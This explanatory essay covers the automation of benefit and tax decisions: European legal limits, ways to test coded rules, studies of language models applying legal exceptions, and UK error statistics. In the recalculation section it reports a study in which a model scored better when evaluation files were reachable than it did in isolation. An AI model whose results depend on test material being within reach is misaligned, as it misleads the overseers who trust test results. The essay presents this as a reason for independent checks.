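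These are impressions, and nobody measured how many decisions were wrong before and after the reform, how many appeals succeeded or how long an auditor needed to check a case. The evaluation therefore cannot show whether digital-ready laws are easier to oversee.

The secretariat's counts of draft bills are more informative. Between the 2018-19 and 2019-20 sessions, the share that met the principle on automated processing rose from 9% to 31%, while the share with simple and clear rules rose only from 24% to 31%. The secretariat also counted the bills to which each principle was relevant. If all the bills that met a principle were among these, compliance rose from about 20% to 60% of relevant bills for automation, but only from 57% to 61% for simplicity. Ministries had become much better at writing law that a computer could apply, but hardly any better at writing simple law. The counts cover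 only two sessions and the secretariat did the scoring, but the difference is what one would expect if ministries can remove discretion from rules without removing the exceptions.

Older laws had barely changed. Five of the eight senior officials said their ministry had not systematically assessed its existing legislation. They also found it hard to apply the principles to political agreements, and several pointed out that politicians have often settled the important questions before anyone drafts a bill. A drafter can therefore tidy the wording of a means test but usually cannot remove it.

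The agency reviewed the programme again four years later in *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2025), which draws on documents and discussions with ministries and outside groups. Ministries now adopt about 80% of the secretariat's recommendations in whole or in part, and the agency judges that the rules have generally become simpler and easier to administer. However, it bases this judgement mainly on how ministries work, and again gives no error rates or oversight costs. As before, no ministry was systematically revising older law, which limits what new bills can achieve because most of them amend an existing act and have to work within its structure.

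### Finland's two conditions

Finnish law lets an authority leave a decision entirely to a machine only if the task involves no case-by-case consideration or a person has already dealt with the part that does. *Automated decision-making*, a page by the Legal Register Centre, a Finnish justice agency, sets out these conditions. The automation must follow processing rules defined in advance, and any case that does not meet the conditions goes to an employee. The agency tells people when a machine has decided their case, and anyone who receives a negative decision can apply for an administrative review.

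Programme A would easily pass the Finnish test. Programme B would also pass without its hardship payment, however many kinds of income it counted, because the test is whether a decision needs judgement, not how complex it is. With the hardship payment, an officer would have to decide how much the family with the broken boiler should get, and the computer could then add that sum to the award and pay it. Splitting a claim between a person and a computer in this way seems better than having either one handle the whole programme.

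The law is much stricter for learned models. *AI i den offentlige sektor*, an article by the legal scholars Küçüksu and Olsen (not the Olsen who advises the agency), cites Markku Suksi's work on the Finnish law. Only rule-based systems may make fully automated decisions, though machine-learning systems may support a person who decides. The argument for the distinction is that a coded rule connects the conditions in the statute directly to the result, so a reader can follow the steps. A model trained on past cases has no such list of steps to approve in advance.

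A Finnish authority could not let GPT-5 decide a claim alone, however closely the model followed the law in the accident case. If such a model made fewer mistakes than officers, some claimants would get a wrong decision because of the ban. The benefit is that an overseer can examine the processing rules before anyone applies them, and can trace a wrong payment to a particular rule or fact. With a learned model, the overseer would have to infer its behaviour from tests.

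An officer who accepts every suggestion a model makes could still formally satisfy the Finnish condition. EU data protection law closes part of this gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless there is a specific legal ground. In a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the score plays a decisive part in the outcome, even when a person handles the case afterwards. Küçüksu and Olsen note that nobody yet knows how much influence is decisive. An agency could start by measuring how often its officers overrule the model.

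Danish authorities have been cautious about models that only advise. In 2022 the country's data protection regulator found that councils lacked the legal authority to use Asta, a tool that estimated how long a newly unemployed person would need support. It later reached a similar view of a Copenhagen system for identifying people who might benefit from rehabilitation. In both cases the law already let officials handle the claims, but the regulator wanted clearer permission to handle them with AI. Küçüksu and Olsen object that it treated AI in general as unusually intrusive without explaining why the Copenhagen system was. In a set of publicly funded AI pilot projects, legal doubt was the second most common problem, after problems with data. Only 6 of the 22 completed projects went into use.

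Parliament has since dealt with some of these uses one at a time. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, explains that councils may now use AI in employment services to summarise cases, profile people and suggest measures, but not to make decisions. A broader bill on AI in public administration, drafted in February 2026, lapsed when the government called an election.

### Two German tests

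German law has two different rules on when a machine may decide alone. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, applies to public administration in general. It allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A margin of judgement is latitude in deciding whether a vague condition, such as suitability for a post, has been met. Programme B's hardship payment could not be fully automated under this rule, because an officer has to use judgement to decide what counts as hardship and discretion to decide how much to pay.

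Section 155(4) of the tax code has a looser test. Tax offices may assess tax entirely by machine as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by filling in a field of the tax return reserved for information they think an official should consider. Section 155(4) does not mention discretion, although most tax assessment leaves little room for it. It even lets tax offices attach certain conditions to an assessment automatically if a ministry has ordered this for a whole class of cases, so that the ministry makes the choice once for all of them.

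The Administrative Procedure Act does not govern benefit procedures under the Social Code, which has its own provision on automation, section 31a of Book X. That section uses nearly the same test as the tax code and does not expressly ban automating discretion.

Under section 35a, a lawyer can tell from the statute whether a whole type of decision can be automated. Under the tax code, somebody has to sort millions of individual cases into those that need an official and those that do not, and in practice software does much of the sorting. An overseer then has to check the sorting as well as the decisions. The tax code's rules on risk management partly provide for this by requiring tax offices to send a sufficient random selection of cases to officials, who can use them to test whether the software sorts correctly. But the rules also forbid publishing details of the system if doing so could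 endanger uniform and lawful taxation, so a taxpayer cannot see why the software let a case through.

Still, the looser test has an advantage over the stricter one, because it gives German taxpayers a box in which to report circumstances that the rule's drafters did not imagine. Such cases can arise even when a rule needs no judgement on paper. A similar box would work for Programme A. Most parents would leave it empty, but a parent whose child splits the year between two countries could use it to get a person to look at the claim.

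### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Some systems are not classed as high-risk because they do not materially influence the decision, for example when they perform a narrow procedural task.

According to Küçüksu and Olsen, public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and register its use in an EU database. They must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell claimants that they are subject to the system and, when a decision relies on its output, explain what part it played.

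None of this requires a simpler benefit rule. The same duties apply whether a model applies Programme A or Programme B, though the people overseeing B would have far more to understand. The Act does indirectly favour one kind of technology, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The exclusion depends on whether the rules were written or learned, so it can cover complicated rules. It would cover a conventional rule engine for Programme A, and probably also a system like EFI, since people drafted its intricate time limits and fees.

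As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to benefit systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU institutions agreed to defer them. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, a summary of the provisional deal by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had formally approved the change by 10 July 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Until the new duties start, claimants in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR and national law, along with the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on social scoring, which have applied since February 2025.

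### Does the law change to suit the machine?

If a machine may decide only where no judgement is needed, a government that wants automation has a reason to take judgement out of the law. Gøtze, a law professor in Copenhagen, thinks this is happening in Denmark. He predicts "squareization", in which rigid rules leave less room for people's differences. He accepts that digital-ready law can speed up decisions and treat people more equally, but he thinks the need to digitise should not be the main reason for choosing a fixed rule over a flexible one.

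The agency's own success stories show how this pressure shapes legislation. Legislators defined the "large" farms that must report fertiliser use by area instead of revenue, because public registers already record the land. Cameras in low-emission zones can read a number plate but cannot identify the driver, so the law now holds the vehicle's owner responsible unless the driver accepts the blame. After EFI, the state had 24 million debt records of uneven quality. Parliament let the authorities apply standard assumptions where the data were in doubt, and postponed the expiry of those debts so that collection could continue.

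In each case the law was changed to rely on things a computer could check, but the effects on people differed. Farmland is arguably a better guide to fertiliser use than revenue was. The owner of a van may be held responsible for somebody else's trip. The debt law spared officials from inspecting millions of records by hand, but some debtors lost time limits that would have protected them from claims the state could not document properly. Olsen presents the same law as giving debtors clarity about their rights, which it did, but this was a mixed benefit for those left in a worse position.

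Gøtze's main example of lost rights is the property tax system. In 2023 an agency began sending Denmark's about 2.3 million property owners preliminary valuations produced by a digital model. Many were plainly wrong. Owners could not complain until they received a final valuation, even though the preliminary one could already affect their tax. This is good evidence that a legislature will cut back legal protection to keep an automated system running. It is weaker evidence against simple rules, because a house's value has to be estimated, whereas children can be counted. A flat charge per square metre would have been cruder but much easier to dispute.

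He also argues that fixed rules are slow to improve. Officials who apply a standard can adjust as they see more cases, whereas a mistaken fixed rule stays until somebody changes the legislation. Under a fixed rule, the programmers and whoever picks the number of days make the judgements that officials would have made, as happened with the Dutch student grant.

Defenders of the Danish approach can reasonably answer part of this criticism. Under the guidance, objective criteria are for cases that require no professional discretion, and decisions about a child's welfare should stay with people. Automating routine claims is meant to give staff more time for such decisions. A number in a statute is also public, so members of parliament can argue over a figure such as 250 days before anyone loses money. They would struggle to discover what hundreds of officials had taken "majority of the year"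 to mean. A fixed number therefore makes oversight easier, provided that parliament notices it is making a choice when it sets one.

The Danish procedure makes the loss of discretion harder to notice than it should be. A ministry that departs from the principles must give its reasons in the notes to the bill, so it normally has to explain why it is keeping discretion. Gøtze points out that the notes need not mention that parliament has given up a discretionary rule, so the fixed rule looks like the only option. Requiring reasons for giving up discretion as well would add only a paragraph or two to each bill.

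Norway's new administrative procedure law also limits how the government can introduce automation. Agencies may automate their work if they still meet the ordinary requirements for handling a case, and the government can issue regulations permitting fully automated decisions in particular fields. But Küçüksu and Olsen quote the ministry's explanation that if the underlying rules are too vague to automate, the government needs separate legal authority to make them more precise.

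## Checking that the system applies the rule as written

Once a rule is precise enough to automate, an overseer can treat it as a function that takes facts about a person and returns a payment. To test the system, the overseer chooses sets of facts, works out from the rule what payment each should produce, and compares these answers with what the system pays. A computer can run thousands of these tests in moments, but working out the right answers takes longer because a person has to read and apply the rule each time. The number of answers needed is therefore a fair measure of the overseer's work.

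### How many tests a rule needs

A rule with twelve yes/no conditions allows 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of facts. If a claimant has to meet all twelve, 13 tests can catch a fault in any single condition. In one test the claimant meets every condition, and the system should pay. In each of the other twelve the claimant fails a different condition and meets the rest, and the system should refuse. If a programmer left out the residence condition, the system will wrongly pay the claimant who fails only that one. If the programmer coded it backwards, the system will refuse the claimant who meets everything. The 13 tests could still miss a more unusual fault, such as code that pays people who fail two particular conditions together.

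Programme A needs even fewer tests. Suppose the child must be under 18, live in the country and live with the claimant. Four tests cover those conditions, and a few more check the multiplication for families with one, two and five children.

Programme B is harder to test because its exceptions affect one another. Suppose savings of more than £16,000 rule out a claim, unless the excess is compensation for an injury. That exception lasts for a year after the money arrives, or indefinitely if the money is in a trust. A tester working through this rule clause by clause might write the first five tests below. Now suppose the programmer misread the last clause and exempted any money in a trust, wherever it came from.

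| Savings over £16,000 | Excess is compensation | Arrived over a year ago | In a trust | Correct result | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Pay | Pay |
| Yes | No | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Pay | Pay |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay | Pay |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Refuse | Pay |

The faulty program passes the first five tests but fails the sixth, which could be a family with a recent £20,000 inheritance in a trust. Four facts allow 16 combinations, and the program gets only two of them wrong. A tester who did not suspect this mistake would have to try all 16 to be sure of finding it. Five tests would have been enough if the four facts had been plain requirements.

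The same arithmetic applies to longer rules. If k of the twelve conditions interact and the rest are plain requirements, testing every combination of the interacting ones and each of the others once takes

2ᵏ + (12 − k)

tests. That is 24 tests if four conditions interact, 260 if eight do and 4,096 if all twelve do. A thirteenth plain requirement would add one test, but a thirteenth condition that interacted with all the others would double the total to 8,192. A means test with a dozen separate requirements can therefore be easier to test than a universal payment with a handful of tangled exceptions.

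Conditions that involve numbers need extra tests at the threshold. For the savings limit, a tester would try £15,999.99, £16,000 and £16,000.01, because a programmer can easily write "at least" instead of "more than". A child's eighteenth birthday needs the same kind of testing.

Testers can also check the point where a payment runs out. If B takes away 55p for every pound earned above an allowance, as Universal Credit does, the £100 is gone once earnings are about £182 above it. At £200 the formula gives minus £10, and a program without a floor at zero might deduct that from something else the family is owed. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found this mistake in RuleArena Tax, a public test of how well language models apply tax rules. The program that produced the official answers had left out an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative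 result, which in one case turned a $703 tax bill into a $387 refund. Models could therefore lose marks for following the form correctly, and restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 official answers.

### Rules as code

Rules as code means writing legal rules in a form that a computer can execute and test. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues did this for the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states rules and the computer works out what follows from them. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) credits them with showing that a program could faithfully represent a statute's routes, exemptions and overrides. Sergot's program used a convention called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false unless the program can prove it. A benefits system built this way would assume an exception did not apply if the claimant had not mentioned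 the facts behind it.

Governments took up the idea much later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates the practice from New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. In 2020 New South Wales put its community gaming regulation into code, and the state's consumer agency built a compliance tool on it. The French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language designed for legislation.

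Coding a law can expose mistakes in earlier programs that apply it. *Catala* (2021), which introduced the programming language of that name, used French family benefits as a case study. The rules take up 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders, and the coded version ran to about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. While writing it, the researchers found a mistake in OpenFisca, an existing program that calculates the same benefits. OpenFisca had wrongly applied the income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, an error that tests on mainland families alone would not have revealed.

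Language models can now turn written rules into code. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested this on food-benefit and Medicaid rules in 2025 and described the field as still at an early stage. Models have improved a lot since then, but different models can still code the same text differently. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine leading models each code ten provisions of EU law. They then used a solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts that satisfy a formula, to find every case on which two versions disagreed. Of the 304 pairs of versions with enough in common to compare, about half gave different results in at least one case.

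Some of the differences were errors, and others came from ambiguity in the law. For example, eight of the models disagreed on whether the AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for the police. Four applied the exception for law enforcement to any police use, and four applied it only to data that the police had acquired lawfully. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause. Each model's code contained only one reading, so an official who saw only one version might not have realised that another was possible.

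Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each provision, without the guidelines or case law a lawyer would consult, so the models might agree more often in practice. Their method still helps an overseer because it reduces the number of answers people have to work out. The solver can search all 4,096 combinations of twelve conditions, and a lawyer needs to check only those where the two versions differ.

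### Language models and nested exceptions

An agency could also give a language model the statute and the claimant's facts instead of writing the rule as code. The accident case that GPT-5 decided correctly depended on a single question, whereas Simpson and colleagues tested models on rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. All three researchers are affiliated with Aethis, which makes a rule engine that competes with the models in the study, so they have an interest in showing that models fail.

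The 225 test cases covered four areas, and each model received the full rules and a list of facts about the applicant. Forty-three of the cases concerned the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which applicants can meet in several ways. In March 2026 the leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, got all 43 right.

Another set of 68 cases used an invented law on who may crew a spacecraft. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 61. Opus rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours, apparently because it treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age.

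All seven of Opus's mistakes were refusals of people who qualified. The researchers ran each of the seven cases ten times, and Opus got all 70 attempts wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. They also told it to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but Opus now wrongly approved 20 applicants, including some with 499 flight hours.

By April most of the original failures had gone. The researchers used the same instructions and test software, and the model had the same name, but Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 cases right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly, from 62 to 60. Nobody had announced a new version of either model, and Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models had changed without notice. That is plausible, although they also had to correct one earlier result because of a known fault in their test software and withdraw another because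 of a suspected one.

The Aethis engine got every case right in both months, but this is weak evidence because the researchers marked the answers against the same coded rules that the engine runs. They also wrote 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models went wrong. A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, where a language model read the text and extracted the facts for the engine. The combined system got 900 right. On the six tasks that the researchers chose at random, its lead over two Claude models was small enough that it could be due to chance.

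A further test in April used 20 harder cases about construction insurance. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason a little before answering, and 19 on its default setting. Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's strongest model, got 18. One of its two mistakes was on a project worth £499 million, just below a £500 million threshold in the policy.

Xiao and Cai, of Amazon Web Services and Iowa State University, tested three newer but smaller models on tax rules: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. In one set of 96 cases, the official scoring program accepted only eight or nine answers from each model because it deleted decimal points, reading $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. With the scoring corrected, each model got between 87 and 91 right. However, the test accepts any answer within about 10% of the correct one, which would allow Programme A to pay £91 for a child instead of £100.

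The same models got between 220 and 261 of the 300 RuleArena tax returns right when marked against corrected official answers. Each had one attempt and no calculator or other tools, so a stronger model that could run code would probably do better. But neither test isolates nested exceptions, so Simpson and colleagues' finding still needs an independent check. Models also make mistakes with American food-benefit rules. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the best score on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), at 77%, although that test measures how well models help people navigate the programme.

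Testers should also include cases where the facts do not settle the answer. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models often judged that a legal conclusion followed from a text when the text left the question open. A solver working from a formal version of the same text was more likely to find the information insufficient. A benefits system that filled such gaps with assumptions might pay or refuse a claim when it should have asked the claimant for more information.

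### Recalculating every payment

A model that passes a test may still misapply the rule later. One safeguard is independent recalculation, in which a second program works out every payment again from the same facts. People who have not seen the model write this program from the law. The agency holds back any payment for which the two results differ.

The second program for Programme A would be little more than a multiplication. For Programme B without its hardship payment, a second team would have to code the deductions for earnings and the whole savings rule, including the trust exception. Running either program would take little computing time. Simpson and colleagues report that their engine takes less than a millisecond per decision. At that speed, one computer could check one payment for each of the 23 million people DWP serves in under six and a half hours.

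Recalculation is especially useful if a model may behave differently under test. The unannounced changes to Claude are one documented reason to worry about this. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives another. Bae asked language models to write code from the Korean law that defines small and medium-sized firms, and ran the first tests in the same folder as the project's files. Bae discarded the results after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of the 78 logs. In those tests, the model had named the correct revenue limit every time when given no legal text. When Bae repeated the same cases in an isolated folder, it named the correct limit 60% of the time.

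In both examples, an agency relying on the test result would have misjudged how the model would perform in use, although neither example shows a model trying to deceive anyone. Recalculation avoids this problem because it checks the real payments, so it does not matter why the model's behaviour changed.

For this to work, the second program has to be independent of the first, because running the same code again proves very little. When Xiao and Cai reran the program behind the official answers to a set of bankruptcy problems, it reproduced its own inconsistent figures. The recalculation also has to start from the original facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 50 of 69 problems when Xiao and Cai gave it the flawed figures as completed steps, and all 69 when they left those figures out.

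Two programs can also agree on a total by accident. In one tax case that Xiao and Cai examined, a woman called Alice supports her father, Bob, and the law allows a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The official program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, but still reached the correct total of $4,000. Comparing totals would not have revealed the error. The same logic would give a taxpayer with no dependants no exemption at all, so recalculating varied cases is more likely to expose this kind of fault than recalculating one case many times.

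The reading of the law is the hardest thing to keep independent. In the contract-law provision that Vernie and Grabmair studied, comparing two models revealed that one required both of two conditions when either was enough. The comparison could not reveal another mistake that both models made. Bae cites an Australian experiment in which legally trained people coded the same copyright law differently unless they first agreed on the meaning of key terms. If an agency's two teams settle the terms together, comparing their work will produce fewer false alarms, but they may both build in the same misreading. It would be safer to let them work separately at first and have a lawyer resolve the differences.

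Recalculation doesn't work as a check when the answer depends on judgement. Bae also studied German decisions on whether hospitals treat enough patients to go on performing certain operations. Part of that law depends on whether there are "justified substantial doubts", and decision-makers applied this standard differently from year to year. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that still qualified rose from 34% to 64%. A program that copied the first year's practice would have flagged many of the last year's decisions as errors, but a departure from earlier practice doesn't show that a decision is wrong.

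For the same reason, a second program cannot confirm that £80 was the right hardship payment for a family with a broken boiler. It can still check whether the family qualified for the basic award, whether the £80 was within any legal maximum and whether the system added it correctly. It is therefore worth recording the hardship payment separately, because if a model produces only a single total for Programme B, even the parts that follow fixed rules become hard to check.

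### Checking food-benefit notices in California

An outsider who cannot run the agency's system may still have the letter explaining its decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that checks such letters against a coded version of the law. The paper applies it to CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, where counties must send claimants a notice giving the legal basis for a decision.

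First, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, translated the state's CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each labelled with the regulation it came from. It then translated the county's explanation into the same form, and other software extracted the facts of the case. A solver then checked whether the rules, facts, explanation and decision could all be true together. If they could not, it returned a short list of the rules that conflicted.

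In one case, a man living alone in San Diego earned about $728 a month and received about $1,950 in unemployment benefit, which put him over an income limit of $2,082. The county stopped his food benefits, citing his income, and the solver found this consistent. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income regulation.

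Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla ran this check on 50 decisions from the state's public record of appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, savings and other resources, and student status. They tested each decision in its original and reversed form, making 100 tests. The system classified about 98% correctly, and all the errors were in the student cases.

It was less good at identifying which regulation had been breached. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalised both missing the right regulation and naming irrelevant ones, it scored from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. A list that includes irrelevant regulations is still a useful start for a claimant preparing an appeal, but someone would have to read the regulations listed.

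The high accuracy probably overstates how well the system would do in practice, because reversing the decision creates an unusually obvious error. Few counties would tell someone that their income was too high and then approve the claim. A county is more likely to use the wrong income limit. The hearing record for the man in San Diego gives two limits for a person living alone, $1,354 normally and $2,082 for a wider category of households. His income was above both. For someone with an income of $1,800, the decision would depend on which limit applied, and the reversed cases do not test whether the system would notice that a county had used the wrong one.

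Each test case also depended on a single regulation, whereas real decisions often involve several, and the coded rules leave out discretion. No agency has adopted the system. It checks only whether the explanation justifies the decision. A county's notice could pass if it gave a lawful reason based on the wrong income figure, and a notice to an ineligible claimant could fail because the stated reason didn't support the decision. Even so, the method works on any decision that comes with written reasons, whether an officer, a rule engine or a language model made it. A legal aid lawyer could run it without the agency's help.

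### Whether the code matches the law

All these methods compare the system with a coded rule, or with answers someone worked out from their own reading of the law. They can confirm that the system does what the coders intended, but if the coders misread the law, the system can pass every test and still pay the wrong amount, in the same way every time. Simpson and colleagues accept this about their own engine, which is guaranteed only to execute the rules it has.

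Bae's Korean study is a rare attempt to measure the gap. Listed companies in Korea state in their annual reports whether they count as small or medium-sized, which provides a record independent of the person coding the law. Bae coded the rule by hand and compared its results with 10,901 of these statements from 2015 to 2023. The results matched the statements 89.1% of the time.

One source of error was a provision outside the main text of the law. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, a transitional clause let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. Without that clause, the coded rule matched 83% to 86% of the statements for 2015 to 2017. Adding it raised the figure to about 90%. Two teams working from the main text could both have left the clause out, and recalculation would then have shown perfect agreement between them.

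In a sample of 60 of the remaining mismatches, about a third seemed to come from a test of company ownership that Bae had not coded, and about a quarter from events before the records began. Benefit agencies could likewise check their coded rules against records that their programmers did not write, such as appeal decisions.

Records cannot settle every question about what the law means. The same Korean clause also limits a firm's right to a separate three-year grace period, but its wording can be read in two ways. A firm either has to wait until its transitional protection ends before using the grace period or, on the stricter reading, loses the grace period altogether. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the company statements, of which 130 fitted the stricter reading and 59 the more generous one. Bae found no court decision or official guidance on the point. The majority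 may be right, but the statements show only how companies understood the law, and a court could still side with the minority. If it did, or if it found the rule itself unlawful, a system that had passed every check would have been wrong about every firm the clause affected.

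## Checking the facts about each person

Even a correctly coded rule needs correct facts, and each condition adds another fact that somebody has to collect, verify and keep up to date. A date of birth needs checking only once, but the agency may not find out about a change in earnings unless the claimant reports it.

### A new partner under Programmes A and B

Suppose a mother of two lives alone until her boyfriend moves in at the start of March. Under Programme A, she gets £200 a month before and after he moves in. Her children still live in the country, so she has nothing to report and the agency has nothing to check.

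Under Programme B, the agency has to find out that he has moved in and decide whether they live as a couple, which may take judgement if he has kept his own flat. It also needs to know his savings and monthly earnings. If he earns £300 a month above the allowance, and B cuts the award by 55p for each of those pounds, the award falls by £165, from £200 to £35. If the agency hears about him only at the end of May, it will have overpaid her by £495. If he leaves in August and she does not report that either, it will then underpay her by £165 a month.

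Recalculation would not catch any of this, because the second program would start from the same file, which still describes a single mother.

Under the definitions in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the £495 is official error if she told the agency in March and nobody acted. It is claimant error if she did not report the change but nobody suspects her of dishonesty. It is fraud if she could reasonably have known that his arrival mattered and reviewers suspect that she hid it, even if the evidence would not support a conviction.

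Some simple arithmetic shows why a long list of facts causes trouble. If a claim depends on k facts, and each has a chance p of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

as long as the errors are independent. If p is 2%, that comes to about 6% for three facts and 22% for twelve. But facts differ so much that the kind of fact can matter more than the number. Ten facts that each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, as dates of birth might, spoil only about 1% of claims. A single fact with a 10% chance, such as a self-employed plumber's income last month, spoils 10% of them. (These percentages are invented, and real errors are not independent, since one new partner can make several facts wrong at once.)

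### What British reviewers found

DWP estimates each year how much it pays wrongly. For the year ending March 2026, its reviewers randomly sampled 13,043 claims across six benefits. They compared each file with other official records and then interviewed the claimant, usually by telephone. For means-tested benefits, they also asked for bank statements.

| Benefit | Overpaid, share of spending | Underpaid through official error, share of spending | Claims paid wrongly, per 100 | Main causes |
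|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Pension | 0.2% | 0.3% | 7 | Gaps in National Insurance records |
| Universal Credit | 8.5% | 0.4% | 24 | Undeclared earnings, partners and savings |
| Pension Credit | 10.0% | 1.3% | 37 | Undeclared savings, long stays abroad |
| Personal Independence Payment | 2.3% | 0.2% | 4 | Unreported improvements in a claimant's condition |

The State Pension goes to people aged 66 or over who have enough qualifying years on their record of National Insurance contributions. Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. The two means-tested benefits, Universal Credit and Pension Credit, have by far the highest rates of overpayment and the most incorrect claims.

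The share of claims that are wrong can give a misleading idea of the money involved. State Pension has a larger share of wrong claims than Personal Independence Payment, but its errors make up a smaller share of spending. More than half of the overpaid Pension Credit claims were wrong by less than £10 a week, even though the reviewers ignored errors of 10p or less.

Checking facts this thoroughly takes far more work than checking calculations. Each interview lasts about 30 minutes to two hours, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), and producing the statistics takes the equivalent of about 151 full-time staff. The statistics are based on about 0.05% of the claims to the benefits they measure. At the same rate, reviewing every claim once a year would take roughly 300,000 people. One computer could recalculate a payment for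 every DWP claimant in an afternoon.

### How much of the loss is official error

The split by source shows how much an agency could save by never making a mistake itself.

| Benefit | Fraud, £m | Claimant error, £m | Official error, £m | Total overpaid, £m | Official share of overpayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | 5,420 | 690 | 610 | 6,720 | 9% |
| Pension Credit | 210 | 280 | 120 | 620 | 19% |
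| Personal Independence Payment | 410 | 210 | 50 | 660 | 8% |
| State Pension | 0 | 170 | 60 | 230 | 26% |

(The Department for Work and Pensions rounds each figure separately, so some rows do not add up exactly.)

DWP overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending, and would still have overpaid 7.7% if it had made no mistakes. Better software would not prevent all of those mistakes, because they include delays and failures to act on a claimant's letter as well as wrong calculations. An AI system that applied the rules of Universal Credit perfectly would therefore leave at least nine-tenths of the overpayments in place.

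Official error looks more important when underpayments are counted. DWP underpaid Universal Credit claimants by £350 million, all through official error. This figure excludes money that claimants missed because they failed to report something, which DWP counts separately. For the State Pension, official error caused £390 million of underpayments and £60 million of overpayments, together nearly three-quarters of the £620 million that DWP overpaid or underpaid. An overseer of the State Pension has much less error to find than an overseer of Universal Credit, and most of that error is the government's own.

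The method also slightly understates official error. Suppose DWP overpays a claim by £100. The claimant's hidden savings alone would account for all of it, and an official's mistake alone would account for £30. The total can't exceed the £100 overpaid, so the statisticians count fraud first, then claimant error, then official error. They therefore record £100 of fraud and no official error. DWP says this affects only a small proportion of errors.

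The head of the National Audit Office objects in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from another benefit that DWP itself pays. DWP treats an error as official if the "business unit" handling the claim already had the true facts, so knowledge held in another part of the department may not count. The dispute matters for accountability, but DWP's failure to take other benefits into account caused only about £62 million of its £9.9 billion of overpayments, less than 1%.

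### How much better data could remove

Most of the facts that DWP staff are missing about claimants are not in the department's files. Connecting its computers would let staff see more of what the department already holds, but would not supply those facts. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives the main causes of Universal Credit overpayments, which came to £6,350 million in 2024-25. Undeclared earnings accounted for £1,621 million, undeclared partners for £1,164 million and undeclared savings for £938 million.

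Savings are the easiest of these to check, because banks already know the balances. Legislation introduced in January 2025 was meant to let DWP require banks to help verify claimants' eligibility. Even if DWP had always known every balance, it would have avoided at most 15% of Universal Credit overpayments that year. The figure for Pension Credit is about 39%, and perfect records of foreign travel could have prevented another 20%.

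Earnings are harder to check. Most of the undeclared earnings belonged to self-employed people, who have to report their own income each month. Bank records would show money arriving in a plumber's account, but not how much of it was spent on pipes, and they would not include any cash the plumber never deposited.

Whether someone has a partner is even harder to check, because no register records when two people start running a household together. Data can show that they share an address, but flatmates share addresses too. A model could use such clues to choose cases for review, but an officer would still have to ask the couple about their lives.

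As a rough illustration, if better data had removed all the errors about Universal Credit claimants' savings and half of those about their earnings, overpayments would have fallen by about 28%, from a rate of 9.7% to 7%. This would have saved around £1.7 billion a year, but the rate would still have been many times that of the State Pension. In its 2022 business case for Universal Credit, DWP aimed for 6.5%.

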